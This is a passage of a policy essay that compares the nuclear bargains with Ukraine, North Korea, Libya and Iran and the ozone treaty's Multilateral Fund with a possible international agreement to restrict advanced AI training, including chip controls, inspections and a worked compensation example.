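Payment has helped persuade states to give up nuclear weapons or limit nuclear programmes, but in the four best-known bargains, with Ukraine, North Korea, Libya and Iran, it was combined with heavy pressure. The payments mostly covered commercial costs or took the form of sanctions relief. None of the four states got a promise of military protection, and states that had negotiated the bargains later attacked Ukraine, Libya and Iran.

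### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had between them. It also left some 2,500 smaller tactical warheads, which went to Russia in the first half of 1992. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), written by a former American diplomat who took part in the negotiations over the strategic warheads, describes those talks.

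Ukraine would have struggled to keep the weapons. Launching the missiles required orders from both Kyiv and Moscow. The warheads would last no more than 10 to 15 years, and Ukraine had no site for testing new ones. Ukrainian officials concluded that a nuclear force would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, but kept their review secret, possibly to protect their bargaining position. Ukraine had also declared in 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, that it would not have nuclear weapons.

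The presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed a deal in January 1994. The payments came in three parts:

- **Fuel.** Russia paid for the uranium in the strategic warheads with fuel rods for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. In the first ten months it would send rods containing 100 tons of uranium, and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to get started.
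- **Debt relief.** Russia agreed to write off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's debt, to pay for the uranium in the tactical warheads.
- **Dismantling.** The United States promised at least $175 million towards destroying missiles, silos and bombers.

Russia made its promise about the tactical warheads in a private letter because it feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. In the ozone talks, the United States had also worried about setting a precedent. The payments also resembled the Multilateral Fund's agreed incremental costs, since they covered the commercial value of the uranium and the expense of dismantling, and nobody tried to price the weapons' value in deterring an invasion.

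Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine security assurances in a separate document, the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, and to consult if a question arose about these commitments. Their promise to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, applied only if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons (*Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession*, 1994).

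Ukraine had asked for a treaty with security guarantees, and the United States refused. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "guarantee" and "assurance", so the Americans had both delegations confirm on the record that it meant only "assurance", the weaker commitment. Ukrainian officials asked what Washington would do if Russia broke its word. According to Averre (2026), in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*, Pifer recalls telling them that Washington would not send troops but would "do things", which nobody ever specified.

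The exchange of warheads for fuel went smoothly. Russia and Ukraine agreed monthly schedules, so either could stop deliveries if the other fell behind, much as the Fund can withhold an instalment. The last warheads left Ukraine on 31 May 1996. Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders had no end date, but Ukraine now had nothing left to withhold if Russia broke it.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and its foreign minister declined to attend a planned consultation in Paris. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and the war is now almost five years old. Negotiators are still arguing over what security guarantees Ukraine should have. On 19 November 2026 the American envoy Jared Kushner said that Russia appeared willing to accept guarantees like those NATO members give each other (Associated Press, *US says Russia open to NATO-style security guarantees for Ukraine*, 2026). A week later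 a source told a Ukrainian news outlet that Russia opposed such guarantees (Meduza, *Russia opposes granting Ukraine security guarantees modeled on NATO's Article 5*, 2026).

Pifer rejects the argument that Ukraine should have kept the weapons, because most of the infrastructure for maintaining them was in Russia and the West would have avoided close relations with Ukraine. He helped to negotiate the deal, so he has a reason to defend it, but the technical obstacles were real. Leonid Kuchma, who signed the memorandum as Ukraine's president, told Averre that he had trusted Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's leader, and could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Vladimir Putin. Kuchma now wants any new agreement to specify who will do what, and in which circumstances.

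### North Korea

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze the reactors and related plants that could supply it with plutonium for bombs. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), the deal postponed dismantling them for at least five years. It also postponed an inspection of suspected nuclear waste sites by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). North Korea kept its used reactor fuel, from which it could extract plutonium.

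In return, it would get two nuclear power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with a total capacity of 2,000 megawatts, by 2003. Until the first was ready, it would also receive 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year. The oil was meant to replace the energy lost by shutting down the old reactors, so the principle was again close to incremental cost. According to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization*, Japan and South Korea paid for most of the reactor project and the United States contributed to the oil. The three countries had set up the organisation, a consortium known as KEDO, to carry out the deal.

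The reactors would have cost about $4 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear North Korea*. Estimates of the oil's cost range from $50 million to $65 million a year. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, North Korea diverted some of the oil to its armed forces in 1995, and KEDO then installed meters.

The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons. The two countries were to reduce barriers to trade and move towards exchanging ambassadors.

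The deal collapsed in 2002, when American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working on enriched uranium, another route to a bomb. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea announced in December that it would restart its frozen plants, and it expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of the month. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The first new reactor was unlikely to be running before 2008, five years late, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

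North Korea therefore broke the spirit of the deal by enriching uranium, while the other side was far behind on its largest payment. The deal still stopped plutonium production for about eight years, and in return North Korea received oil worth at most about $500 million but no working reactor. It tested its first bomb in 2006 and five more by 2017. In 2022 it passed a law declaring its status as a nuclear power irreversible.

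### Libya

Libya bought most of its nuclear weapons programme from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. It had drawings of a bomb and centrifuges for enriching uranium, but no working enrichment plant. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up the programme, its chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The most sensitive nuclear equipment left the country within a few months.

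Libya's reward was an end to its isolation. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004, which let American oil companies return, and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. UN sanctions had already ended in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility for the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya paid a large sum to rejoin the world economy, having agreed to give the victims' families up to $2.7 billion.

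Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, got better relations with the West, but no treaty protected him from attack. How much he feared an attack is disputed. The United States had invaded Iraq in March 2003, and that October Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. But Libya had already offered in 1999 to discuss its chemical weapons, when sanctions were the main pressure on it.

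In 2011 Gaddafi tried to crush an uprising in Libya. NATO countries, including Britain and the United States, bombed his forces under a UN mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed him that October. Western governments had not promised to stay out if Gaddafi put down a revolt, so they did not break the terms of the 2003 disarmament deal. But North Korea's foreign ministry said during the bombing that the West had used the deal to make Libya easier to invade.

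### Iran

Iran's 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China restricted a nuclear programme that Iran had largely built itself. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds for ten years, keep only a small stock of low-enriched uranium for fifteen years, and accept extensive IAEA inspections. In exchange, the other countries lifted nuclear-related sanctions, but they did not promise not to attack Iran. The sanctions relief allowed Iran to sell more oil and recover tens of billions of dollars of its own money from foreign banks.

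The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. The Trump administration argued that the deal did too little to restrict Iran's nuclear programme and ignored its missiles and its role in regional conflicts. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran was complying at the time, and it continued to comply at first. It began to exceed the deal's limits as American sanctions tightened, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of what security agreements can teach about governing AI.

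By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA can no longer establish the stockpile's size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

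In June 2026 the United States and Iran agreed to an initial deal that included the security promise missing from the 2015 nuclear deal. Each promised not to start a war against the other and to respect its sovereignty, according to Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026). Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium. The Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that Iran could export oil immediately, but that the United States would waive sanctions rather than end them permanently. The payment would therefore be easy to reverse.

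These promises had not brought the inspectors back by November. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran has also never let the agency inspect an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025. It may be hiding something, or it may fear that inspections would help an enemy choose targets, but either way permission to sell oil has not been enough to get inspectors back in.

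### Civilian technology in exchange for restraint

The NPT, which took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members, is the nearest thing to a permanent scheme of benefits for restraint in military technology. It allows only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to have nuclear weapons, and they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members give up the option of building a bomb, accept inspections and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA helps them use it in medicine, farming and electricity generation, with voluntary contributions of roughly €90 million a year in the early 2020s, the same order of magnitude as the Multilateral Fund's average spending.

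Wasil and colleagues conclude that agreements use such benefits to encourage countries to join. But there is little evidence that civilian nuclear technology persuaded many governments not to build nuclear weapons, and some evidence that it helped countries build them. In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann compared civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 with the history of weapons programmes. Countries that received more civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they faced a military threat. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern in 2014 for IAEA assistance related to nuclear fuel.

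In 2017 Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, published the more reassuring finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek weapons. He argued that civilian technology makes a bomb easier to build, but also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. A country that depends on imported fuel or reactors has a reason not to anger its suppliers.

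These results are hard to interpret because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help. The studies also compare countries that received more or less assistance, and do not test whether the offer persuaded anyone to join the treaty. Most members had no serious weapons programme to give up. India, Pakistan and Israel, which wanted nuclear weapons, never joined. In 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear technology while it remained outside the treaty. The ozone treaty's trade ban was designed to prevent such exceptions.

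If Fuhrmann is right, the history of civilian nuclear help gives reason to worry that sharing AI technology could draw a lagging country into the race.

### Comparing the bargains

| | Ukraine | North Korea | Libya | Iran (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gave up** | A complete arsenal | Plutonium production | An unfinished programme | Most enrichment, for a limited time |
| **Payment** | Fuel, debt relief, dismantling costs | Oil and two reactors, never finished | End of sanctions | Relief from sanctions |
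| **Security promise** | Respect for its borders | No nuclear threat or attack | No treaty protection | None |
| **Could it rebuild?** | Only at great expense | Yes, quickly | Only with foreign suppliers | Yes |
| **Who broke the deal?** | Russia | North Korea, while the reactors were years late | Neither side, strictly | The United States, then Iran |

Pressure accompanied payment every time. Ukraine expected to be isolated from the West if it kept its weapons. The United States was seeking UN sanctions against North Korea in 1994 and considered bombing its reactor. For Libya and Iran, most of the payment was sanctions relief, which the paying country can easily reverse. The threat of renewed sanctions can deter cheating, but the recipient has little protection if the paying country's government changes, as happened to Iran when the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018.

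The two sides in these bargains also have conflicting interests in how much the recipient can rebuild. The payer wants the change to be permanent, while a recipient that can restart its programme has some way to respond if the payer cheats. Ukraine gave up all its nuclear weapons and had no comparable threat to make when Russia broke its promise. Iran kept its scientists and some of its centrifuges, so it could respond to the American withdrawal by enriching more uranium. North Korea kept almost everything and restarted its programme within months.

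These four cases make it harder to offer money and a written assurance to a state that fears for its survival. Ukraine, Libya and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons at the time, were later attacked by states that had negotiated with them, while North Korea built nuclear weapons and was not attacked. A government might conclude that disarming is dangerous, though these cases are not enough to show it. North Korea also has China as an ally and artillery that can reach Seoul. Iran was attacked after it had exceeded the deal's limits, and its nuclear activity was the main reason given for the strikes.

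Military alliances have offered stronger protection. South Korea began a secret bomb programme in the early 1970s, and the United States warned that continuing could endanger their alliance. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975. American troops were stationed there, so an attack would probably have drawn in the United States. The United States could hardly offer China that kind of guarantee in an AI race, because China would mainly fear the United States.

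Four famous cases cannot show how often payment works, because they leave out governments that rejected an offer and those that gave up weapons without one. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990 without being paid, as the threats it faced were receding and apartheid was ending. The four bargains also combined payment with pressure and security promises, so the effect of each cannot be measured. All four recipients were much weaker than the United States or Russia.

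### The closest match for an AI rival

Iran in 2015 is the closest precedent for a country just behind the leader in AI, such as China. Iran had its own experts and an advanced programme, could resume work if the deal failed, and distrusted the United States, whose promises mattered most. But China already has nuclear weapons and one of the world's two largest economies, so attacking it would be far more dangerous and sanctions would put less pressure on it. A pause might also do more harm to an AI programme, which could be obsolete after five years if its rival continued, whereas centrifuges left idle that long can still enrich uranium.

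There is even less precedent for a bargain between great powers. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Unlike CFCs, the most powerful AI might have no ready substitute. The paper also notes that great powers have never accepted monitoring as invasive as the IAEA's inspections of smaller states.

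In the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their strategic warheads from more than 10,000 each to no more than 6,000. Both accepted the same limits, so neither was paying the other to accept second place. After the Soviet collapse, the United States helped Russia pay for destroying weapons and securing nuclear material. That money made it easier for Russia to carry out cuts it had already agreed to, which is closer to what the Multilateral Fund does than to paying a rival to fall behind. Even this restraint proved fragile. Russia stopped allowing inspections under a later treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine.

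## Which other conditions of the ozone deal are missing, and which of its tools could be reused?

The ozone negotiators had advantages besides low security stakes. CFC makers could profit from selling replacements, the benefits of the phase-out far exceeded its costs, and governments had decades to correct mistakes. An AI agreement would start without these advantages, although the concentrated supply of advanced chips could make a trade ban more effective than it was for CFCs. An AI fund could reuse most of the Multilateral Fund's methods to pay a country far from the frontier, but few of those methods would work on a close rival of the leader.

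### Replacements that CFC makers could sell

In the mid-1970s, the American chemical company DuPont was the largest CFC producer, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity, and began looking for alternatives. DuPont (1986) later explained in a position statement that by 1980 its researchers had found compounds that suited some uses of CFCs but not all. The company then stopped funding the work. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, point out that customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs. New scientific reports had also cut the predicted loss of ozone from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent, so regulation looked less likely. DeSombre finds no sign that DuPont or its competitors continued the research in secret.

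DuPont resumed its research into CFC substitutes in 1986, when a treaty looked likely, and that September it backed international limits on CFCs. It had commercial reasons. An American ban on most CFC aerosols in the 1970s had left producers with too many factories and low prices. The substitutes would probably sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and they were hard to make, so DuPont would face less competition. Refrigerator makers could tolerate the higher price because refrigerant was a small part of their costs. But nobody would buy the substitutes in quantity unless governments restricted CFCs.

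In March 1988 company officials thought replacements for CFCs in their main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont had filed 20 patents for HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989 and began selling them in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*. An American tax on ozone-depleting substances made the new chemicals easier to sell. It rose from $1.37 per pound of CFC-11 in 1990 to $5.35 by 1995, when many of the taxed substances cost three times what they would have without it.

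Barrett calls the starting conditions for ozone "unusually favorable", partly because the companies that made the harmful chemicals were the best placed to make their replacements. The treaty's expert panels, many of whose members came from the industries concerned, identified alternatives for each use, and governments tightened the limits as alternatives appeared. A company that invented a substitute could therefore expect a new ban to bring it customers. The Fund also brought customers to companies in rich countries, because recipients spent much of its money on those companies' equipment, chemicals and expertise.

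For many everyday purposes, today's AI models could substitute for more powerful ones. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using existing AI, and would also exempt narrow systems such as self-driving cars. But a developer that wants to build superintelligence would not accept an older model instead, the way a refrigerator maker could accept an HFC. The closest counterpart to the HFC would be a superintelligence that its developers could show to be safe. Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to build one and that finding out could take decades.

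In 1986 an American industry group expected that fully satisfactory alternatives to CFCs would "not become available in the foreseeable future", but companies were selling the first ones two years later. Rules on AI might likewise make safety research more profitable. However, the chemists knew what they were looking for and could test a new compound for toxicity and harm to ozone. AI researchers have no comparable test of how a system more capable than themselves would behave.

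A halt would also deprive AI companies of their most important future product, whereas DuPont expected to earn more after the CFC ban. Chip designers might be closer to DuPont's position. Scher and colleagues want chips to have tamper-resistant mechanisms that would let inspectors confirm how customers use the chips. If governments made these mechanisms compulsory, customers would have to replace their old chips, and the designers could sell them new ones. But the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would also ban the largest training runs, which would reduce demand for chips, so the designers could still lose overall.

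### What the phase-out cost and what it saved

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the costs and benefits of the original 1987 treaty for the United States in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). Environment Canada's *Le bon choix au bon moment* (1997) summarised a study of the strengthened treaty's global effects. The EPA's figures are in 1985 dollars and the Canadian ones in 1997 US dollars.

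| Estimate | Area and period | Costs | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, with the treaty | United States, to 2075 | $21 billion | $3,575 billion |
| EPA, if the United States acted alone | United States, to 2075 | $21 billion | $1,373 billion |
| Environment Canada | World, 1987–2060 | $235 billion | $459 billion, plus 333,500 deaths from skin cancer avoided |

The EPA's estimate of the benefits for the United States is much larger than the Canadian study's estimate for the world, mainly because the two studies counted deaths differently. The EPA expected that, without controls, ozone loss would cause about 3.7 million extra deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2075, many of whom would fall ill in the following century. It valued each life at $3 million. The Canadian study stopped at 2060 and put no price on lives, so its $459 billion covers only fisheries, farming and building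 materials. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) adds rough values for the deaths and illnesses avoided and estimates a net benefit of about $900 billion.

All these figures depend on debatable assumptions, but even if the EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the costs. The costs were also lower than expected. For example, aerosol makers that replaced CFCs with hydrocarbons cut their spending on propellants by up to 80 per cent. The $4.5 billion that the Fund had approved by June 2026 is about 2 per cent of the worldwide cost in the Canadian study, before any adjustment for inflation. Paying developing countries therefore added little to the cost of a policy whose benefits to the donors already far exceeded its costs.

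Sunstein argues that ozone was not a true prisoners' dilemma for the United States, because it would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country had. This helps explain why the American government pushed for the treaty. A favourable cost-benefit study by the president's economic advisers had helped settle an argument within the Reagan administration about CFC controls. But acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage. The forecasts Sunstein cites put ozone loss by 2100 at 50 per cent with no controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent with the treaty. The United States still needed other countries to act, and some of them had less to gain. Skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, which Sunstein suggests may be one reason why developing countries wanted payment.

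No official estimate has played a similar part in decisions about AI. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. These are opinions about something that has never happened, whereas the EPA could start from known rates of skin cancer. The losses from a halt are just as uncertain, because they would include medicines and economic growth that advanced AI might have brought. Officials who disagreed about the ozone figures could still agree on what to do, but an official who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent will probably think a halt justified almost whatever is lost, while one who puts it at one in a million may think it a terrible waste.

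### Counting producers and catching cheats

AI compares fairly well with CFCs in having few producers. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. Having few developers helps less once a company publishes a model, because anyone can then copy it indefinitely, whereas a canister of CFCs ran out.

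Catching cheats was difficult even with CFCs. DeSombre explains that customs officers could not treat a canister of CFCs as evidence of a crime, because recycled CFCs were legal and looked the same as new ones. Smugglers could also declare that a shipment was only passing through the United States, then keep it there. In some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value smuggled.

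Inspectors of AI chips would face the same ambiguity, since a company can use the same chips to run a permitted model or train a forbidden one. They would also lack an equivalent of the air samples that exposed the illegal production of CFC-11 in China. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. They would also interview researchers, because better methods can improve AI without larger training runs.

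Their draft would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² computing operations, and would ban those above 10²⁴. A rough calculation shows how quickly a country could break these limits. It assumes that each Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, about 40 per cent of its maximum.

| H100 chips | Cost at 2025 prices | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
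|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 8,000 | $250 million | 52 minutes | 4 days |

Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings because such a group would need about five years for a banned training run. But 1,000 hidden chips could finish one in a month, far less than the roughly six years scientists took to notice the return of CFC-11. A single successful run could produce a dangerous system that its developers could copy immediately.

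Inspection is also more politically sensitive for AI. In November 2026, members of the ozone treaty could not agree on operating arrangements for new monitoring stations, which only sample the air. Inspecting AI would require entering data centres that might also hold military or commercial secrets.

### Decades for ozone, months for AI

Developing countries faced their first limits on CFCs 25 years after the first scientific warning and 12 years after governments signed the treaty. Members used this time to strengthen a weak treaty, partly through a procedure called adjustment, which DeSombre thinks has received too little attention. Two-thirds of the members, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, can tighten the timetable for a chemical that the treaty already covers. The change binds every member six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it,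 without ratification. Members used this procedure to replace the original target, a 50 per cent cut in rich countries' CFC consumption by 1998, with a complete phase-out by 1996.

An AI agreement could use the same procedure to lower its limits on computing power, but the six-month notice period is a long time in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so the American lead could disappear during one notice period. They also cite forecasts from 2025 that AI will be able to automate AI research between 2028 and 2033. After that, progress to superintelligence might take only months or a couple of years. By comparison, the Fund's Executive Committee took about seven years to agree how much to pay factories to give up HFCs.

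Better methods also weaken any fixed limit on computing power. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, 1,000 chips could do after two years what had taken 8,000 at the start. A kilogram of CFC-11, by contrast, destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1987. Because methods keep improving, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. If the restrictions worked, they would slow progress and give governments more time, but governments would have to negotiate the agreement while AI was still advancing at full speed.

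### Chips in place of the trade ban

The best reason to think an AI agreement could be easier to enforce than the ozone treaty is that very few countries can make advanced AI chips. The ozone trade ban put little pressure on countries that made their own CFCs. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the leading chips. Scher and colleagues would ban exports of both chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside their treaty. Those countries could not buy new chips and would struggle to make their own.

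For most countries, losing access to AI chips would be a more serious threat than losing access to CFCs. They would have more to lose by staying out, so they would need less payment to join. The main exception is China, whose participation matters most. It can already make AI chips, though less advanced ones, so a ban would again put the least pressure on it.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 also shows that export controls have gaps. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. The company had trained the model's underlying system on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export rules. A country can also keep using the chips it already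 owns for years after a ban.

Governments may not want to enforce a ban consistently either. CFCs earned their makers little by the late 1980s, whereas advanced chips are extremely profitable. The United States decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which suggests that controls can give way to commercial or diplomatic interests. A country that expects this to happen again has less reason to accept limits on its AI.

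Chip controls would also need a different purpose. A country could escape the ozone trade ban by joining the treaty and following its rules. Since 2022, American chip controls have aimed mainly to keep China behind, and China cannot end them by accepting safety limits. To make them work like the ozone ban, the United States would have to promise to lift them for countries that joined an AI agreement and passed inspection. It could easily promise this to a distant competitor, but it would be reluctant to send its best chips to its closest rival.

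### Which of the Fund's tools would carry over

The table gives a judgement on how well six of the Fund's tools would work with a distant country and with a close rival.

| Tool | Distant country | Close rival |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed cost formula | Works for computing, electricity and inspections | Leaves out the loss of position |
| Equal voting | Works for decisions about money | Adds little, since each side can already refuse a deal |
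| Instalments after verified cuts | Work while there is still something to withhold | Too small and too slow |
| Independent secretariat | Works if its staff are independent of AI companies | Can keep records, but each side will rely on its own intelligence |
| Cut-off date | Works if governments set it early | Locks in the leader's advantage |
| Later deadlines | Work for paperwork and ordinary safety rules | Give the rival time to catch up |

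An independent secretariat would be valuable and one of the easiest tools to reuse. At its third meeting, the Fund's Executive Committee rejected every work programme the implementing agencies submitted because the programmes were confusing and overlapped. The Committee gradually let its secretariat comment on proposals and send back weak ones before meetings. DeSombre reports that people involved generally regard the secretariat's review as the most important check on a project. An AI fund would need similar staff to question what countries claim to have lost. Many of the best-qualified people work for the companies that would sell the computing, so the fund would have to pay well and prevent conflicts of interest.

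Equal voting would give distant countries more influence over payments than they would have under Plan A or the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. But it would be a poor way to respond to a suspected breach, because either half of the Fund's committee can block a decision, and an illegal training run could finish while the two halves argued. An AI agreement could let both halves vote on money but give a technical body the power to suspend payments and access immediately, subject to a later appeal.

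Later deadlines for developing countries would need the most care. The ozone treaty could let these countries use more CFCs for ten years because the extra damage was limited. A country with ten years to train whatever it liked could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement, so the ban on dangerous training would have to apply to everyone from the start. Developing countries could safely have longer to set up a regulator, register their smaller groups of chips or apply safety standards to ordinary products.

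The cut-off date would also have to come earlier than it did for ozone, when the Committee refused to pay for plants built after July 1995. A country can buy chips much faster than it can build a chemical factory. Negotiators should choose a date before they announce compensation, and refuse to pay for chips ordered after that date.

### An example: giving up a training cluster

Suppose a country with no leading AI company plans to buy 8,000 H100 chips. The chips would cost $250 million at the 2025 price, and the building, electricity and staff would cost another $100 million over five years. The country wants the cluster for its universities, hospitals and public services, and hopes to sell its own models. The cluster could pass the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in about four days. The country agrees to cancel it and rent computing power abroad, which it may use only to run existing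 models and do permitted research. All the figures below are invented except the price of the chips.

| Item, over five years | Country's request | Accepted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Renting equivalent computing power | $420 million | $420 million |
| Cost of the cluster, now avoided | $0 | −$350 million |
| Site, power connection and cancelled contracts | $60 million | $40 million |
| Inspections and record-keeping | $15 million | $15 million |
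| Lost profit from selling its own models | $200 million | $55 million |
| Prestige and independence | $100 million | $0 |
| **Total** | **$795 million** | **$180 million** |

Most of these items have a market price. The fund subtracts the $350 million that the country saves by not building the cluster. It also rejects $20 million spent on the site because the country signed those contracts after the cut-off date. Lost profit is harder to settle, as it was for India's CFC producers, and the two sides negotiate a figure. The fund pays nothing for prestige or independence, so the deal will fail if the government cares more about those than about the money.

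The result is $22,500 for each chip the country gives up. Like the Fund's price per kilogram, this figure helps the committee compare requests. It would need frequent revision, because chips become more powerful and better methods let each one achieve more.

Inspectors then have to confirm that the country has no hidden chips or computing sites. They first compare the country's own count of its chips with sellers' and customs records. After that, chip sellers report every large delivery, and electricity companies report new sites that use more than a megawatt, which is slightly less than 1,000 H100 chips and their servers need. Inspectors can visit any of these sites at short notice. The foreign companies that rent out the computing power check that customers are not using it for banned training.

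The fund could release the money in this order:

1. It pays $30 million when the country has cancelled its orders and inspectors have confirmed the first count.
2. It pays $25 million at the end of each of the next five years if the country passes inspection.
3. It pays the last $25 million two years later, after a final inspection.

The agreement could also deduct $45,000, twice the price of a chip, for every chip that goes missing. A country that could not account for 500 chips would lose $22.5 million, or most of a year's instalment. Suspending the rented computing would be a stronger penalty, because the computing is worth $84 million a year and suppliers can cut it off within hours.

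A supplier could also use this power to pressure the country over something else. To limit this risk, the country could rent from companies in at least two countries and require a decision by the fund before any of them could suspend service for a breach. The donors could also put the full $180 million in a trust account at the start, so that the country wouldn't depend on a three-yearly budget like the one that fell far short of the experts' estimates in November 2026.

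This design is weakest after five years. If computing needs continued to halve every eight months, about 45 chips could then do the work of the original 8,000. Inspectors could not find so few chips by their electricity use. The agreement would therefore have to slow research as well, or the fund would have paid for only a few years of safety.

### The same deal with a close rival

The fund's design fails in several ways if the recipient is a rival country with a million advanced chips and a company six months behind the leader. The fund would refuse to pay for independence, which the rival's government would most want to protect. The fund also could not ask the rival to rent computing from abroad, because the rival would then depend on the country it feared.

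Inspection would also be much less reliable. A distant country would struggle to hide 1,000 chips, because buying them would be one of the largest purchases in its history. But inspectors who counted a million chips with an error of only 1 per cent could miss 10,000, more than the whole cluster in the example. A rival with its own chip factories could also add chips that appear in no foreign seller's records.

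Losing a $25 million instalment would hardly deter such a country if it expected to win the race, and it could catch up in secret for up to a year between annual inspections. Larger instalments would not solve this, since the country could take the money for several years and then race.

A few of the Fund's tools could still help the two leading countries if both agreed to hold back. A neutral secretariat could keep a shared register of chips and record each inspection, and a cost formula could set what each government owed its own companies for cancelled projects. Each government would comply mainly because the other did, so they would need inspections frequent enough to expose a breach before either could gain a decisive lead.
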